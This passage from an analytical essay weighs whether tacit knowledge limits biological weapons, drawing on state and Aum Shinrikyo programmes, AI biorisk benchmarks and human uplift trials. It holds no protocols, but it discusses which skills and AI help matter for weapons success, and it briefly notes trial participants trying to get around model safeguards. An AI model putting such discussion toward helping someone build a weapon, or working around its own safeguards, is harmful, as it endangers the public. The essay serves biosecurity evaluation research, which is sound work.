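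By the time President Nixon ended the programme in 1969, it could research, produce and test biological weapons, but Egert notes that it had not produced one that suited military doctrine. This is only weak evidence that tacit knowledge was the obstacle, because the scientists had the skills and could share them. The lack of a suitable weapon had at least as much to do with what the armed forces wanted and were willing to pay for.

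Iraq's programme was short of skill, partly because of the government's own actions. The programme involved about a hundred people. Hymans says it started with a reasonably strong scientific base, but the regime then replaced professional scientists with loyal members of the ruling Ba'ath party. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also cites violent political interference, secrecy, frequent interruptions and poor organisation. Smithson (2025) argues in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, using the Soviet and Iraqi cases, that political factors can shape everything from the choice of agent to how a programme does its research and testing.

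Ben Ouagrham-Gormley offers South Africa as evidence that scientists don't always do good work when governments leave them alone, because its programme had complete freedom from political and military control and still achieved little. Hymans questions whether the programme failed, since its main task was to develop weapons for assassination, and death squads used them extensively.

### Aum Shinrikyo

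Aum is the most relevant case for people who worry about terrorists rather than states. The cult was worth about $1 billion, by the estimate in Second Thoughts, and its members included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a study of its weapons programmes, *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. His team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row.

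Aum tried and failed to make biological weapons, but it did make the nerve agent sarin. It released the sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 20 people and making thousands ill. Danzig attributed much of the difference to the kind of skill involved. According to GSN's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said that people need a "hands-on feel" for growing bacteria, whereas in chemistry someone with the right training can follow a recipe.

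The comparison is valuable because the same organisation, with the same leader and money, succeeded with chemical weapons and failed with biological ones. But it does not isolate the difference between biology and chemistry. Danzig noted that the cult's lead biologist had trained as a virologist but was working with bacteria. A cult with a good bacteriologist and a poor chemist might have had the opposite result.

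Aum's management and secrecy also hurt its weapons work. Senior members did much of the daily work themselves and exaggerated its progress to please the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara. The police were "remarkably lax", but their occasional attention made the cult shelve its weapons work several times. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, Aum also lost know-how when it moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji because of security worries. Asahara eventually wondered whether American claims that biological weapons were easy were a trick to make terrorists waste their time.

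Aum therefore had problems with hands-on skill, management and secrecy at once, and the record does not show which of these problems alone would have stopped it. A reader of Second Thoughts' essay who had worked with DNA called the cult a case of "freakish incompetence" that might not recur. That judgement may be too harsh, but it is hard to refute from one example. Bleek also warns in *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated failure did not deter the cult. A group that keeps trying has more chances to learn, unless somebody stops it.

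Bleek counts Aum's programme as one of only two known attempts by non-state actors to make biological weapons and spread them through the air. The other was the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI attributed to a US Army scientist who had worked with anthrax for many years and who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attempt that killed people came from someone who already had the tacit knowledge, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

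### Counting papers and equipment

Vogel (2013), in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, examines how American analysts assessed biological weapons programmes. Her cases include Soviet anthrax, the mobile weapons laboratories that American intelligence wrongly believed Iraq had, and two experiments in which scientists built genetic material from scratch. She argues that social factors, in laboratories and in government, shaped both the programmes and the analysts' judgements of them.

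Vogel sets out the argument more fully in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, published in a CIA journal. She says that analysts concentrate on papers, materials and equipment, and neglect know-how, troubleshooting and local conditions. The intelligence agencies have reinforced this habit through the people they consult. In 2006 they set up a panel of outside biologists, and Vogel found no sign that it included historians or social scientists. The habit is understandable, because an analyst can count papers and purchases from a distance but cannot count skill. Someone who scores an AI model's written answers has a similar problem.

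One of Vogel's examples is especially relevant to the later argument about AI. In 2002, researchers in New York State made a synthetic poliovirus from materials they could buy, and many people worried that terrorists could copy the published work. Vogel found that the experiment depended on visual judgement, which the researchers had to develop through practice before the experiment worked. Other people failed to repeat it even with free access to the materials and written protocols. She says even specialists in the virus have found the skill hard to acquire.

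A published paper can also hide how much work went into it. Egert gives the example of a controversial flu study that filled eight pages in the journal Science. A large team working in one place spent ten years preparing the experiment and four more carrying it out. However, the first team to do something usually takes much longer than the next, which knows that it is possible and roughly how. The fourteen years therefore show how much the paper left out, but not how long a competent team would need to repeat the experiment.

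Arms control has been slow to address tacit knowledge. Revill and Jefferson describe it as a "slippery" concept that people define in different ways and often push to the margins when they discuss biological weapons. In 2015, the United States submitted a paper urging members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons, to agree on what it means. Revill and Jefferson also argue that information and communications technology has already worn away parts of the barrier that tacit knowledge creates. If so, the Soviet and Iraqi cases may make the remaining barrier look larger than it is, because those scientists worked without the online videos and discussion forums that a beginner can use now.

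### The case against the barrier

RAND researchers Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that AI safety assessments wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. They think this assumption has made AI models look safer than they are.

Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge as knowledge relevant to a technical project that people cannot easily put into words. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that, by this definition, knowledge stops being tacit once someone has expressed it. Brent and McKelvey then break the supposed barrier into separate capabilities, which they call "elements of success", and argue that people or AI models can describe each of them in words.

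Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is the Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out a bomb attack in 2011. He had no formal scientific training and no mentor, but he taught himself difficult chemistry from the internet and made explosives. Brent and McKelvey consider his work easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. They also describe earlier efforts to write down in full how to produce viruses.

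The attacker's case shows that a determined person can sometimes learn demanding laboratory work without a teacher, but it does not show that tacit knowledge is unnecessary. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity*, his own notes show that following written instructions was not enough, and that he had to choose between alternatives and repeatedly deal with unexpected problems. He seems to have acquired know-how through practice, as people usually do.

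Researchers also chose his case after he had succeeded, which raises the same problem as the list of successful nuclear programmes. Nobody knows how many people with similar aims tried, failed and gave up. He worked with chemistry, where Aum also succeeded. Complexity is a poor guide to how much practised judgement a task needs, because a long procedure can consist of steps that are each easy to check, while a short one can depend on a single step that takes experience to judge.

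The example is also awkward for an argument about AI because the attacker had only the internet, which would put him in the control group of an uplift study. If the internet is enough for people like him, the danger is greater than many analysts believed, but AI adds less to it. AI would add most for people who want to do the same but can't with the internet alone. One success without AI doesn't show how many such people there are or whether a model would help them.

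To test AI itself, Brent and McKelvey held dialogues with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked for guidance on producing live poliovirus and judged the answers accurate. They conclude that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. In an earlier version of the paper, from June 2025, they called for better benchmarks but added that it might already be too late for useful action.

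This was a written-answer test of models alone, and the two researchers marked the answers themselves. They did not report that anyone carried out the work. If they marked correctly, the test is good evidence that the models could give a great deal of expert guidance in writing, and newer models can presumably do so better. But they chose the same virus as the experiment Vogel studied, in which people had failed despite having written protocols. A model has an important advantage over a protocol, because a user can tell it what went wrong and ask what to do next. The dialogues show that the models can offer such advice, but not whether an inexperienced user could describe the problem correctly or use the reply.

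### From days to years

Jia and colleagues at SecureBio make a more modest and in some ways stronger argument. They accept that some tacit knowledge is a barrier, and in October 2026 they described the full range of skills, from basic technique to expert diagnosis.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
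| Recognising common, documented failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to different equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

The range separates how hard a skill is to put into words from how long it takes to learn, which people easily confuse. Even a thoroughly tacit skill may hold people up for only a week. For example, few drivers can describe exactly how the clutch feels when it begins to grip, but most learners stop stalling the car within a few lessons.

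Jia and colleagues argue that inexperience is not a reliable safeguard because the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills. They note that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, that 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer biological systems, and that some teenagers do such work at home. They add that training materials are easy to find and that many protocols tolerate mistakes.

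These figures show that basic skill is common. They are weaker evidence about whether a beginner could acquire it alone, because most of those students had teachers, working equipment and someone to ask. The estimates of learning time come from the writers' own experience, about sixty years of laboratory work between them, rather than from a trial. But if hundreds of thousands of people already have the basic skills, an attacker need not be a beginner, and written advice could make a large difference to someone who has the skills but lacks a plan.

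The argument depends most on the claim that the simplest misuse stays at the easy end of the range. Jia and colleagues have good reason not to demonstrate this in public, so readers outside the field have to take it largely on trust. The Soviet and American programmes are no test of the claim either, because they were attempting something much more ambitious.

Their essay also doesn't cover how AI affects each skill, which they promise to address in a follow-up. AI might help with more than the easy skills, for which written instructions already exist, because the skills that take people longest to learn are not necessarily the hardest for AI to supply. The hardest skill on their list is diagnosis, which is largely reasoning about evidence, and a model that reasons well might help more with that than with moving liquids accurately.

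### What happens to the knowledge that stays unspoken

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers this kind of argument in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. She does not name Brent and McKelvey, but she criticises analysts who define tacit knowledge as techniques and tips that people can put into words. In her view, this definition keeps only the part of tacit knowledge that AI can supply.

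She describes several "reservoirs" of knowledge, each containing something the others lack. Individuals have personal skill, some of it unconscious. Two people working side by side can pass on an essential habit without either noticing. Communal knowledge tends to disappear when a team breaks up. Organisations have their own ways of reasoning and dividing up work, which can help or hinder learning.

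She also argues that beginners cannot tell good AI advice from bad. Even with perfect instructions, they would lack the skill to carry out the work or adapt it to local conditions. An expert can judge the advice better, but still has to test it in the laboratory. Designing an agent is only the first stage of a weapons programme, and each later stage needs different skills and can ruin the earlier work.

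She is right that Brent and McKelvey's definition cannot settle the matter. If tacit knowledge is whatever people cannot put into words, then the knowledge a model puts in writing was never tacit, but other essential knowledge may still be. To rule that out, someone would have to succeed using words alone.

But her own definition also risks making her position impossible to refute, if every success is taken to show that the person found the tacit knowledge somewhere and every failure that it was missing. Her position becomes testable when she specifies who should fail and at what. For example, if she is right, beginners with excellent written advice should often fail where experienced people with the same advice succeed. Her claim about bad advice also depends partly on the models of the day. As models make fewer mistakes, it matters less that beginners cannot spot them, but the need for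 practice and local adaptation remains.

The communal part of the argument is harder to apply to AI. Soviet scientists needed colleagues because no individual knew enough about every stage. A single model is trained on writing from all the relevant fields, so it might replace some of what a team knows, though it has not learned the unwritten routines of a particular laboratory.

### Which claims the cases can decide

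The case histories show that money, materials and documents are not sufficient. Stepnogorsk had all of them and still needed visitors and years of experiments. The Norwegian attacker's case shows that it is possible to do difficult technical work without a mentor. Few people in this dispute flatly deny either point. They mostly disagree about how likely someone is to succeed, and about how much a model changes that likelihood.

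The historical record is very weak evidence of how likely a programme is to succeed. All three of the smaller programmes that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied failed by her definition. If they were independent attempts, each with a 60% chance of success, all three would still fail about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Three failures can therefore rule out near-certain success, but the task could still be almost impossible or one that most groups would manage. The difference between a 1% chance and a 30% chance matters a great deal for a weapon that could kill millions.

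The rarity of biological attacks also doesn't show that the weapons are hard to make. Cross and Carus (2025) point to their limited military usefulness and the unusually strong taboo against them. If few groups have wanted biological weapons, few would have them even if they were easy to make. An H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of the literature notes that detailed information is scarce, particularly about terrorist groups, and that scholars mostly work backwards from a known outcome. This makes it easy to blame a failed programme's bad management, even though successful programmes have bad management too.

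It is also unclear how far the causes of past failure would apply to a small group with AI. Much of what went wrong in the Soviet Union and Iraq came from bosses, informers and fear. A person working alone has no security service monitoring the laboratory and no superiors to mislead with false results, but also has no experienced colleague to watch and still has to hide from the police. The history does not show whether a small group would gain more from escaping the bureaucracy than it would lose from lacking experienced colleagues.

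Some of the disagreement is about the attacker's goal rather than the difficulty. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studies the whole path to a weapon that reliably causes mass casualties, while Jia and colleagues have in mind the simplest harmful use of biology. She excludes the crude 1984 salmonella attack in Oregon by followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh because it caused only local contamination. Quite possibly, the full path needs a skilled team for years and the simplest misuse does not. A general statement that tacit knowledge is or is not a barrier hides this difference, as does an AI evaluation that does not specify which outcome it is meant to predict.

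The claims about beginners are easier to check. Researchers can give people a harmless laboratory task, with or without AI, and see whether they learn the basic techniques in weeks and finish the work. Hong and colleagues' 2025 trial did much of this, and it had a comparison group, which none of the weapons histories has.

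## Tests that score a model's written answers

Brent and McKelvey chose their own questions for three AI models and marked the answers themselves. A benchmark does this more systematically, with a fixed set of questions, agreed answers and usually a score from human experts for comparison. Developers can run one on every new model, whereas laboratory trials are slow and expensive. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

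### How evaluators write and mark the questions

The simplest benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Ho and Berg think many of these questions resemble those in a science quiz, possibly because the test's makers mainly wanted to help researchers remove hazardous knowledge from models.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) distinguishes such knowledge tests from applied tests, which cover tasks that researchers do. An early applied test is LAB-Bench, released in July 2024 by FutureHouse, an organisation that wants to automate scientific research. It has 2,457 questions in eight categories, including reading figures and searching the literature. Rodriques (2024) explained in *LAB-Bench* that most science tests at the time measured knowledge, and that FutureHouse wanted to know whether a model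 could do scientific work.

ProtocolQA, one part of LAB-Bench, tests whether a model can find errors in protocols, the step-by-step instructions for laboratory procedures. The question writers planted these errors in published protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that planted errors resemble the ones people make in practice, and they point out that anyone who wanted to misuse a protocol could look up the correct version. ProtocolQA also does not cover the more usual problem, in which someone has a correct protocol but the procedure still fails.

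Another weakness of multiple choice is that a model can guess. With four options and one right answer, guessing scores 25%. Some newer tests therefore use multiple-response questions, which show the model between four and ten statements and require it to select all the true ones and none of the false ones. The company Reflection tested its Beam model with this format and gave no partial credit (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Four statements allow 15 possible selections and ten allow 1,023, so guessing rarely works.

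In an open-ended question, the model writes its answer without seeing any options. OpenAI now uses an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, which it lists in the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). A marker has to score each answer against a rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain and sometimes the mistakes it must avoid.

Another AI model now usually marks the answers. For one open-answer test, Reflection used a jury of three models and accepted the majority verdict. All three, one of them in a compressed version, were also among the 13 models it was comparing. The jurors had the reference answers and rubrics, which makes this less circular, because checking an answer against a key is easier than producing one. But a jury can still mark a correct answer wrong if the key does not cover it.

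### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio made the best-known test of practical advice, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), with support from the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the organization recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience and an average of almost six years. Sixty-eight of them contributed over 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

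Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The test covers methods that could be used for both good and harmful ends. It leaves out general laboratory methods and a small amount of material that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

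Removing the searchable questions brings the VCT closer to measuring uplift, because a non-expert with a search engine probably could not have found the answers that a model gets right. But it also makes the questions unrepresentative of a real project. The score does not measure how many of a beginner's problems would be this hard, and an easier problem might stop the beginner first.

SecureBio also gave the test to virologists, who answered only questions in their declared specialties and averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, a leading model in 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. SecureBio found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had already passed the median virologist in February 2024, though it had expected models to be roughly catching up with experts.

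The exact-match rule helps explain why professional virologists score only 22%. Suppose a question has seven statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 80% of the time. If these judgements are independent, the virologist will get the whole question right 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the time. A model that judges each statement correctly 89% of the time will score 0.89⁷, or 44%, which is about twice as high even though it is right about only 9 more statements in every 100. The rule also gives the same zero to someone who misses one minor point and someone who is completely wrong.

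SecureBio offers a different but compatible explanation. The answer key consists of answers that a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts were worse than expected at predicting that consensus. Models may do better because their training data include advice from many specialists, scattered across papers, patents and online forums. If so, they have picked up a lot of weak tacit knowledge.

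The experts' low scores also show that people can do the work without scoring well on the test. In their own laboratories they have familiar equipment, colleagues to ask and the chance to try again. A model that outscores 94% of them at choosing statements is therefore not necessarily more useful in a laboratory than those experts.

Scores have continued to rise. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the VCT and beat every expert who had taken it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so earlier. SecureBio has also made three related tests, on general molecular biology, on human pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse, and on very rare biological knowledge. In November 2026, Reflection published scores on all four tests for 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

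| Test | Expert reference score | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Best open-weight model, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% (21.1% on the newer text-only set) | 52.0% | 56.4% (newer text-only set) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 64.7% | 61.0% |
| World-Class Biology (open answers) | 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% |

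The two VCT scores are not directly comparable because SecureBio released a new version of the test in July 2026 with 279 questions, and Reflection used only the 107 questions without images. Even so, a model that anyone can download now beats the expert reference score on each of these tests by a wide margin.

### The UK institute's tests

The most detailed government results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested more than 30 models since late 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. AISI wrote over 280 open-ended questions for biology and over 280 for chemistry, on topics such as experimental design and laboratory techniques. Its human experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first outscored the biology experts in early 2024 and now score up to 60% higher than they do. Model performance in chemistry is behind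 but catching up.

These percentages are relative to the experts' scores, so a score 60% higher than 38% is about 61%. On questions about experiments that have gone wrong, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or a little over 80%. The experts mostly had PhDs in relevant subjects, but AISI also accepted "equivalent professionals", such as people with four years in biosecurity policy, who might know a lot about regulation but much less about why an experiment failed.

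AISI also has models write whole protocols, which an AI judge marks out of ten. A protocol that scores below five lacks at least one essential component and could not work, so a four is not 80% as useful as a five. Models began to produce feasible protocols in late 2024. They write one in seconds, while an expert takes several hours.

AISI had selected protocols tried in a wet lab, which confirmed that they were feasible. This check is important because protocols could otherwise score well merely by looking right to a biologist, or to an AI model grading in a biologist's place. But testing selected protocols does not show how often a protocol with a passing score would work. It also does not show whether a beginner could carry one out, because a trained scientist knows how to do each step and may correct a vague instruction without noticing.

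### Photographs and messy data

Text-only questions cannot test well the judgement needed to spot a laboratory problem by looking at it. People in a laboratory usually have a dish that looks odd or a reading they don't understand, rather than a neat description of the problem. An experienced colleague who looks at it may see what is wrong at once, but a written description leaves out much of what that colleague would notice.

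AISI's image questions are based on problems that a beginner would face while following a protocol, such as recognising bacterial colonies in a dish, dealing with contamination or reading an instrument. AISI wrote them to resemble a beginner's requests for help. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three tasks. Models used to give far worse answers than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory would, but in mid-2025 they outperformed the experts for the first time.

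This result weakens the argument that a model can pass on only what people have put into words. People normally learn to tell a contaminated dish from a healthy one by looking at many dishes, and a model can apparently learn some of this skill from images. Vogel found that the synthetic poliovirus experiment depended on related visual judgement. However, in a laboratory a person still has to take a usable photograph of the right thing at the right moment, whereas in the test the question writers have already done this for the model.

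BioBasicsBench, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026, has 100 routine tasks in which an AI agent has to interpret raw experimental data. Many other tests use charts and images from scientific papers, which scientists choose because they are clear. But everyday work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, OpenAI argues in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. OpenAI reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but says models still fall short in some areas.

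Users want an adviser to interpret data and also tell them what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to FutureHouse's test of almost the same name, has 20 tasks built from the records of real laboratories. The agent sees everything the laboratory knew at the time and has to commit to the next step. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. Agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

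When Reilly and colleagues added a one-sentence hint, the agents' answers showed that they had the relevant knowledge, so ignorance alone did not explain their failures. An expert might supply such a hint without thinking about it, while a beginner would not know that it mattered, so the same model could be much more useful to the expert. However, the criteria reflect what the laboratory decided, and an agent that proposed a different but equally good experiment would lose marks. Twenty tasks are also too few to rank the agents precisely.

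A larger test had similar results. Liu, Ho and colleagues argue in *LifeSciBench* that most biology benchmarks are narrow and test only knowledge, while research is often ambiguous. They had experts write 750 tasks on realistic research work. According to LabCritics' *LifeSciBench*, each task has about 25 marking criteria, and GPT-5.5 passed only 25.7% of the tasks. GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model for the life sciences, passed 36.1%. GPT-5.5 beat every expert on the VCT, so beating experts on one written test does not guarantee reliable answers on another. The two tests use different scoring rules, so the scores do not show how much harder the LifeSciBench tasks are.

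All these tests depend on someone's opinion of the right answer. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a small OpenAI test, Bio-Probe, that tries to avoid this. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics and asked the model to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. The right answers come from the experiments, and the model cannot have read them.

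### From a good answer to a useful one

A good answer helps only if the user can ask for it. A mechanic can probably diagnose a car if the driver reports a grinding noise from the front left wheel, only when braking. A driver who says only that the car "sounds funny" needs more help but gives the mechanic much less to work with. Most VCT questions resemble the first driver's report, because a virologist wrote them and included the details that a virologist considers relevant.

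SecureBio accepts this objection "to some degree" but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where only an expert could help, and that the VCT covers the problems at that point. Written tests also don't measure the help a model can give by asking follow-up questions. Reflection, for example, allowed each model only one reply per question, whereas in a real conversation the model could ask where the noise comes from and when it happens. Single-reply tests may therefore understate how much a model can help someone who describes a problem badly, even though the expert wording of the questions overstates it.

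Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that beginners cannot spot bad advice also applies to these tests, because evaluators mark each answer against a key that beginners don't have. o3 beat 94% of the virologists but still got more than half of the questions wrong under the exact-match rule. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found from the transcripts of the 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues that models often gave novices incorrect advice.

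Whether a wrong answer matters depends partly on what happens when the user acts on it. If the experiment fails quickly and obviously, the user can report the failure, get better advice, and lose only a day. If it fails weeks later for no visible reason, neither the user nor the model may be able to trace the cause, yet a benchmark scores both errors the same.

Written tests do not measure physical skill, since nobody has to handle anything. Ho and Berg suggest that sceptics may put too much weight on this gap, because virologists do not seem to rank physical skill far above other obstacles. That is a fair reason to think written tests can still be informative, but their scores are not success rates for laboratory work. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support that PhD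 researchers give. SecureBio itself calls it an open question how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk.

### When every model passes

A test is saturated when models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. As of June 2025, Ho and Berg judged LAB-Bench and WMDP to be largely saturated, but not the VCT. A saturated test still shows that a new model is at least as good as the test can measure, but not how much better it is than the last one.

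The comparison with experts can reach its maximum long before the score does. GPT-5.5 got only 52% on the VCT, but it beat all the experts, so no later model can do better by that measure. All 13 models in Reflection's comparison scored above the expert reference on the pathogen test, with scores from 48% to 61%. Beating experts was an alarming result in 2024, but by 2026 it no longer distinguished between these models.

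Small differences in score are not very informative either. The five best models in Reflection's comparison scored within one percentage point of each other on the 100-question pathogen test. A different set of 100 equally hard questions could easily move a model's score by five points, so the order of the top five is weak evidence of which model is better.

A model that answers every question correctly may also score below 100%, because the answer key may contain errors. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' key. If the models are right, a better model will lose marks for correct answers, and the experts who wrote the key may not be able to tell who is right. Experiments could settle some of these disputes, but would remove much of the speed and low cost that make benchmarks attractive.

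SecureBio now publishes its scores on a public dashboard, partly to detect saturation. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) found that OpenAI's newest model remained highly capable but showed no clear jump in biological ability, with some scores higher than those of earlier models and others lower. This might mean that models' progress in biology has slowed, or that the tests are no longer sensitive enough to detect it. Harder tests would help show which.

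### What a low score can rule out

Like *STREAM (ChemBio)*, Ho and Berg find a poor result more informative than a good one, which they call "highly ambiguous". The reasoning is that giving sound advice on paper is easier than helping a beginner complete the work, so a model that cannot do the first is unlikely to do the second. Benchmarks are therefore useful as a cheap first filter, and evaluators can save laboratory trials for the models that pass.

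The filter works only if a low score reflects a lack of knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused to answer over 90% of the questions on the pathogen test. Counting every refusal as a wrong answer would put its score below 10% and make it look harmless, yet on the questions it did answer, it outscored GPT-5.5. Those questions may have been easier, so its true ability is uncertain, but it clearly had some relevant knowledge. Evaluators have to decide whether to measure the model's knowledge or the answers the public version will give, and they have to report refusals separately.

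A stray character can make a model's score falsely low. In Reflection's comparison, some models copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers. The marking software would have treated these answers as missing if Reflection had not corrected for it.

Even a genuine low score on the VCT would leave easier kinds of help untested, because the test consists of hard problems that virologists expect people to get stuck on. A model could fail most of them and still explain basic techniques clearly, find the right tutorial or turn a confusing protocol into a checklist. If Jia and colleagues are right that the simplest misuse needs only foundational skills, that easier help might matter more than expert diagnosis. To rule out a danger, evaluators therefore need to show that the model does badly on easy questions as well as hard ones.

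This use of benchmarks is largely over for the leading models, because they no longer score low. It is still useful for smaller and older models, and for checking whether developers have removed hazardous knowledge from a model before releasing it.

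## Trials in which people write plans with and without AI

A high benchmark score shows that a model can produce a good answer, but a person still has to get that answer from the model. To test whether people can, researchers ask participants to write answers or plans, give only some participants access to a model, and compare the scores. Two trials in 2024 found little or no benefit from AI, while trials since 2025 have found large benefits. Better models probably explain much of the change, but the size of the benefit also depends on how markers score a plan and which ratio researchers publish.

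### The first two trials

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a red-team study, an exercise in which people play the attacker, conducted for RAND. Fifteen groups of three planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with one of two AI models as well. Judges rated the feasibility of each plan on a nine-point scale. Plans written with AI scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64). Groups with one model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only groups, and groups with the other scored 0.56 points lower.

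RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. But the study had so few groups that it could easily have missed a real effect. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that the results were sensitive to who was in each group. According to AI CERTs, the highest-scoring group concentrated on getting around the models' safeguards.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 100 participants. Half were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon, in sessions of up to five hours. Experts marked the answers out of ten without knowing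 who had used AI.

GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift", and none of the differences was statistically significant.

That verdict depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. A researcher who tests 20 useless treatments at the usual 5% threshold should expect one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI used, prevents this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. Five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants make 50 comparisons, and correcting for all of them would lower the threshold from 5% to 0.1%. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else.

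Stricter thresholds mean fewer false alarms but more missed effects. OpenAI pointed out that this is a bad tradeoff for an early-warning test, because missing a dangerous model may do far more harm than a false alarm. It also acknowledged that 100 people were enough to detect only very large effects. The result is therefore compatible with either no benefit or a moderate one.

The biologists' larger gain is hard to interpret too. They used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent time trying to get round its refusals. People with the model also wrote longer answers, which may have inflated their completeness scores, because people who search the web don't always write down every detail they find. As a safety measure, each task concerned a different biological agent so that no one would assemble a complete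 plan. The trial therefore could not test whether anyone was able to assemble one.

Walsh (2024) argued that both studies were more useful as guides to future research than as definitive findings. Dangerous information was easier to find online than OpenAI had expected, yet biological attacks are rare, so the company thought that laboratory access or expertise was more likely to be the bottleneck. This observation may matter more than the scores because, if it is right, the trials measured help with a part of the work that was already fairly easy.

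### Anthropic's trials

In May 2025, Anthropic reported a trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a document describing the models' abilities and risks. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric.

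The control group averaged 25%, people with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and people with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic reported the AI groups' scores as 1.70 and 2.53 times the control group's. By its analysis, a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and 5 or more would create significant additional risk. It considered 2.53 too close to 2.8 to rule out that Opus 4 needed stronger protections.

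These thresholds do not fit the trial well. Because the control group averaged 25%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4, so no model could have reached the upper threshold of 5. The ratio also depends heavily on the control group's average, which comes from only a few people. If that average had been 20%, the same 63% would have given a ratio of 3.15, above the lower threshold, and if it had been 30%, the ratio would have been 2.1. Anthropic gave the control average as 25% plus or minus 13 points, so either figure is plausible.

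The ratio of two groups' marks also doesn't measure the ratio of their chances of success. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. If the markers were right, no plan in any group would have worked, so the risk ratio for working plans is undefined (zero divided by zero).

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents the trial as an update to the earlier finding of no difference, because models had improved so much since 2023. That improvement is probably the main reason the results differed. But Anthropic had also removed the safeguards and used a different marking scheme, so comparing its trial with RAND's cannot isolate the effect of better models. Anthropic's own series of trials is better evidence of that effect, because under Deloitte's updated rubric the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a ratio of 1.53, lower than both newer models.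 Few other developers were publishing comparable trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists a trial only for Anthropic.

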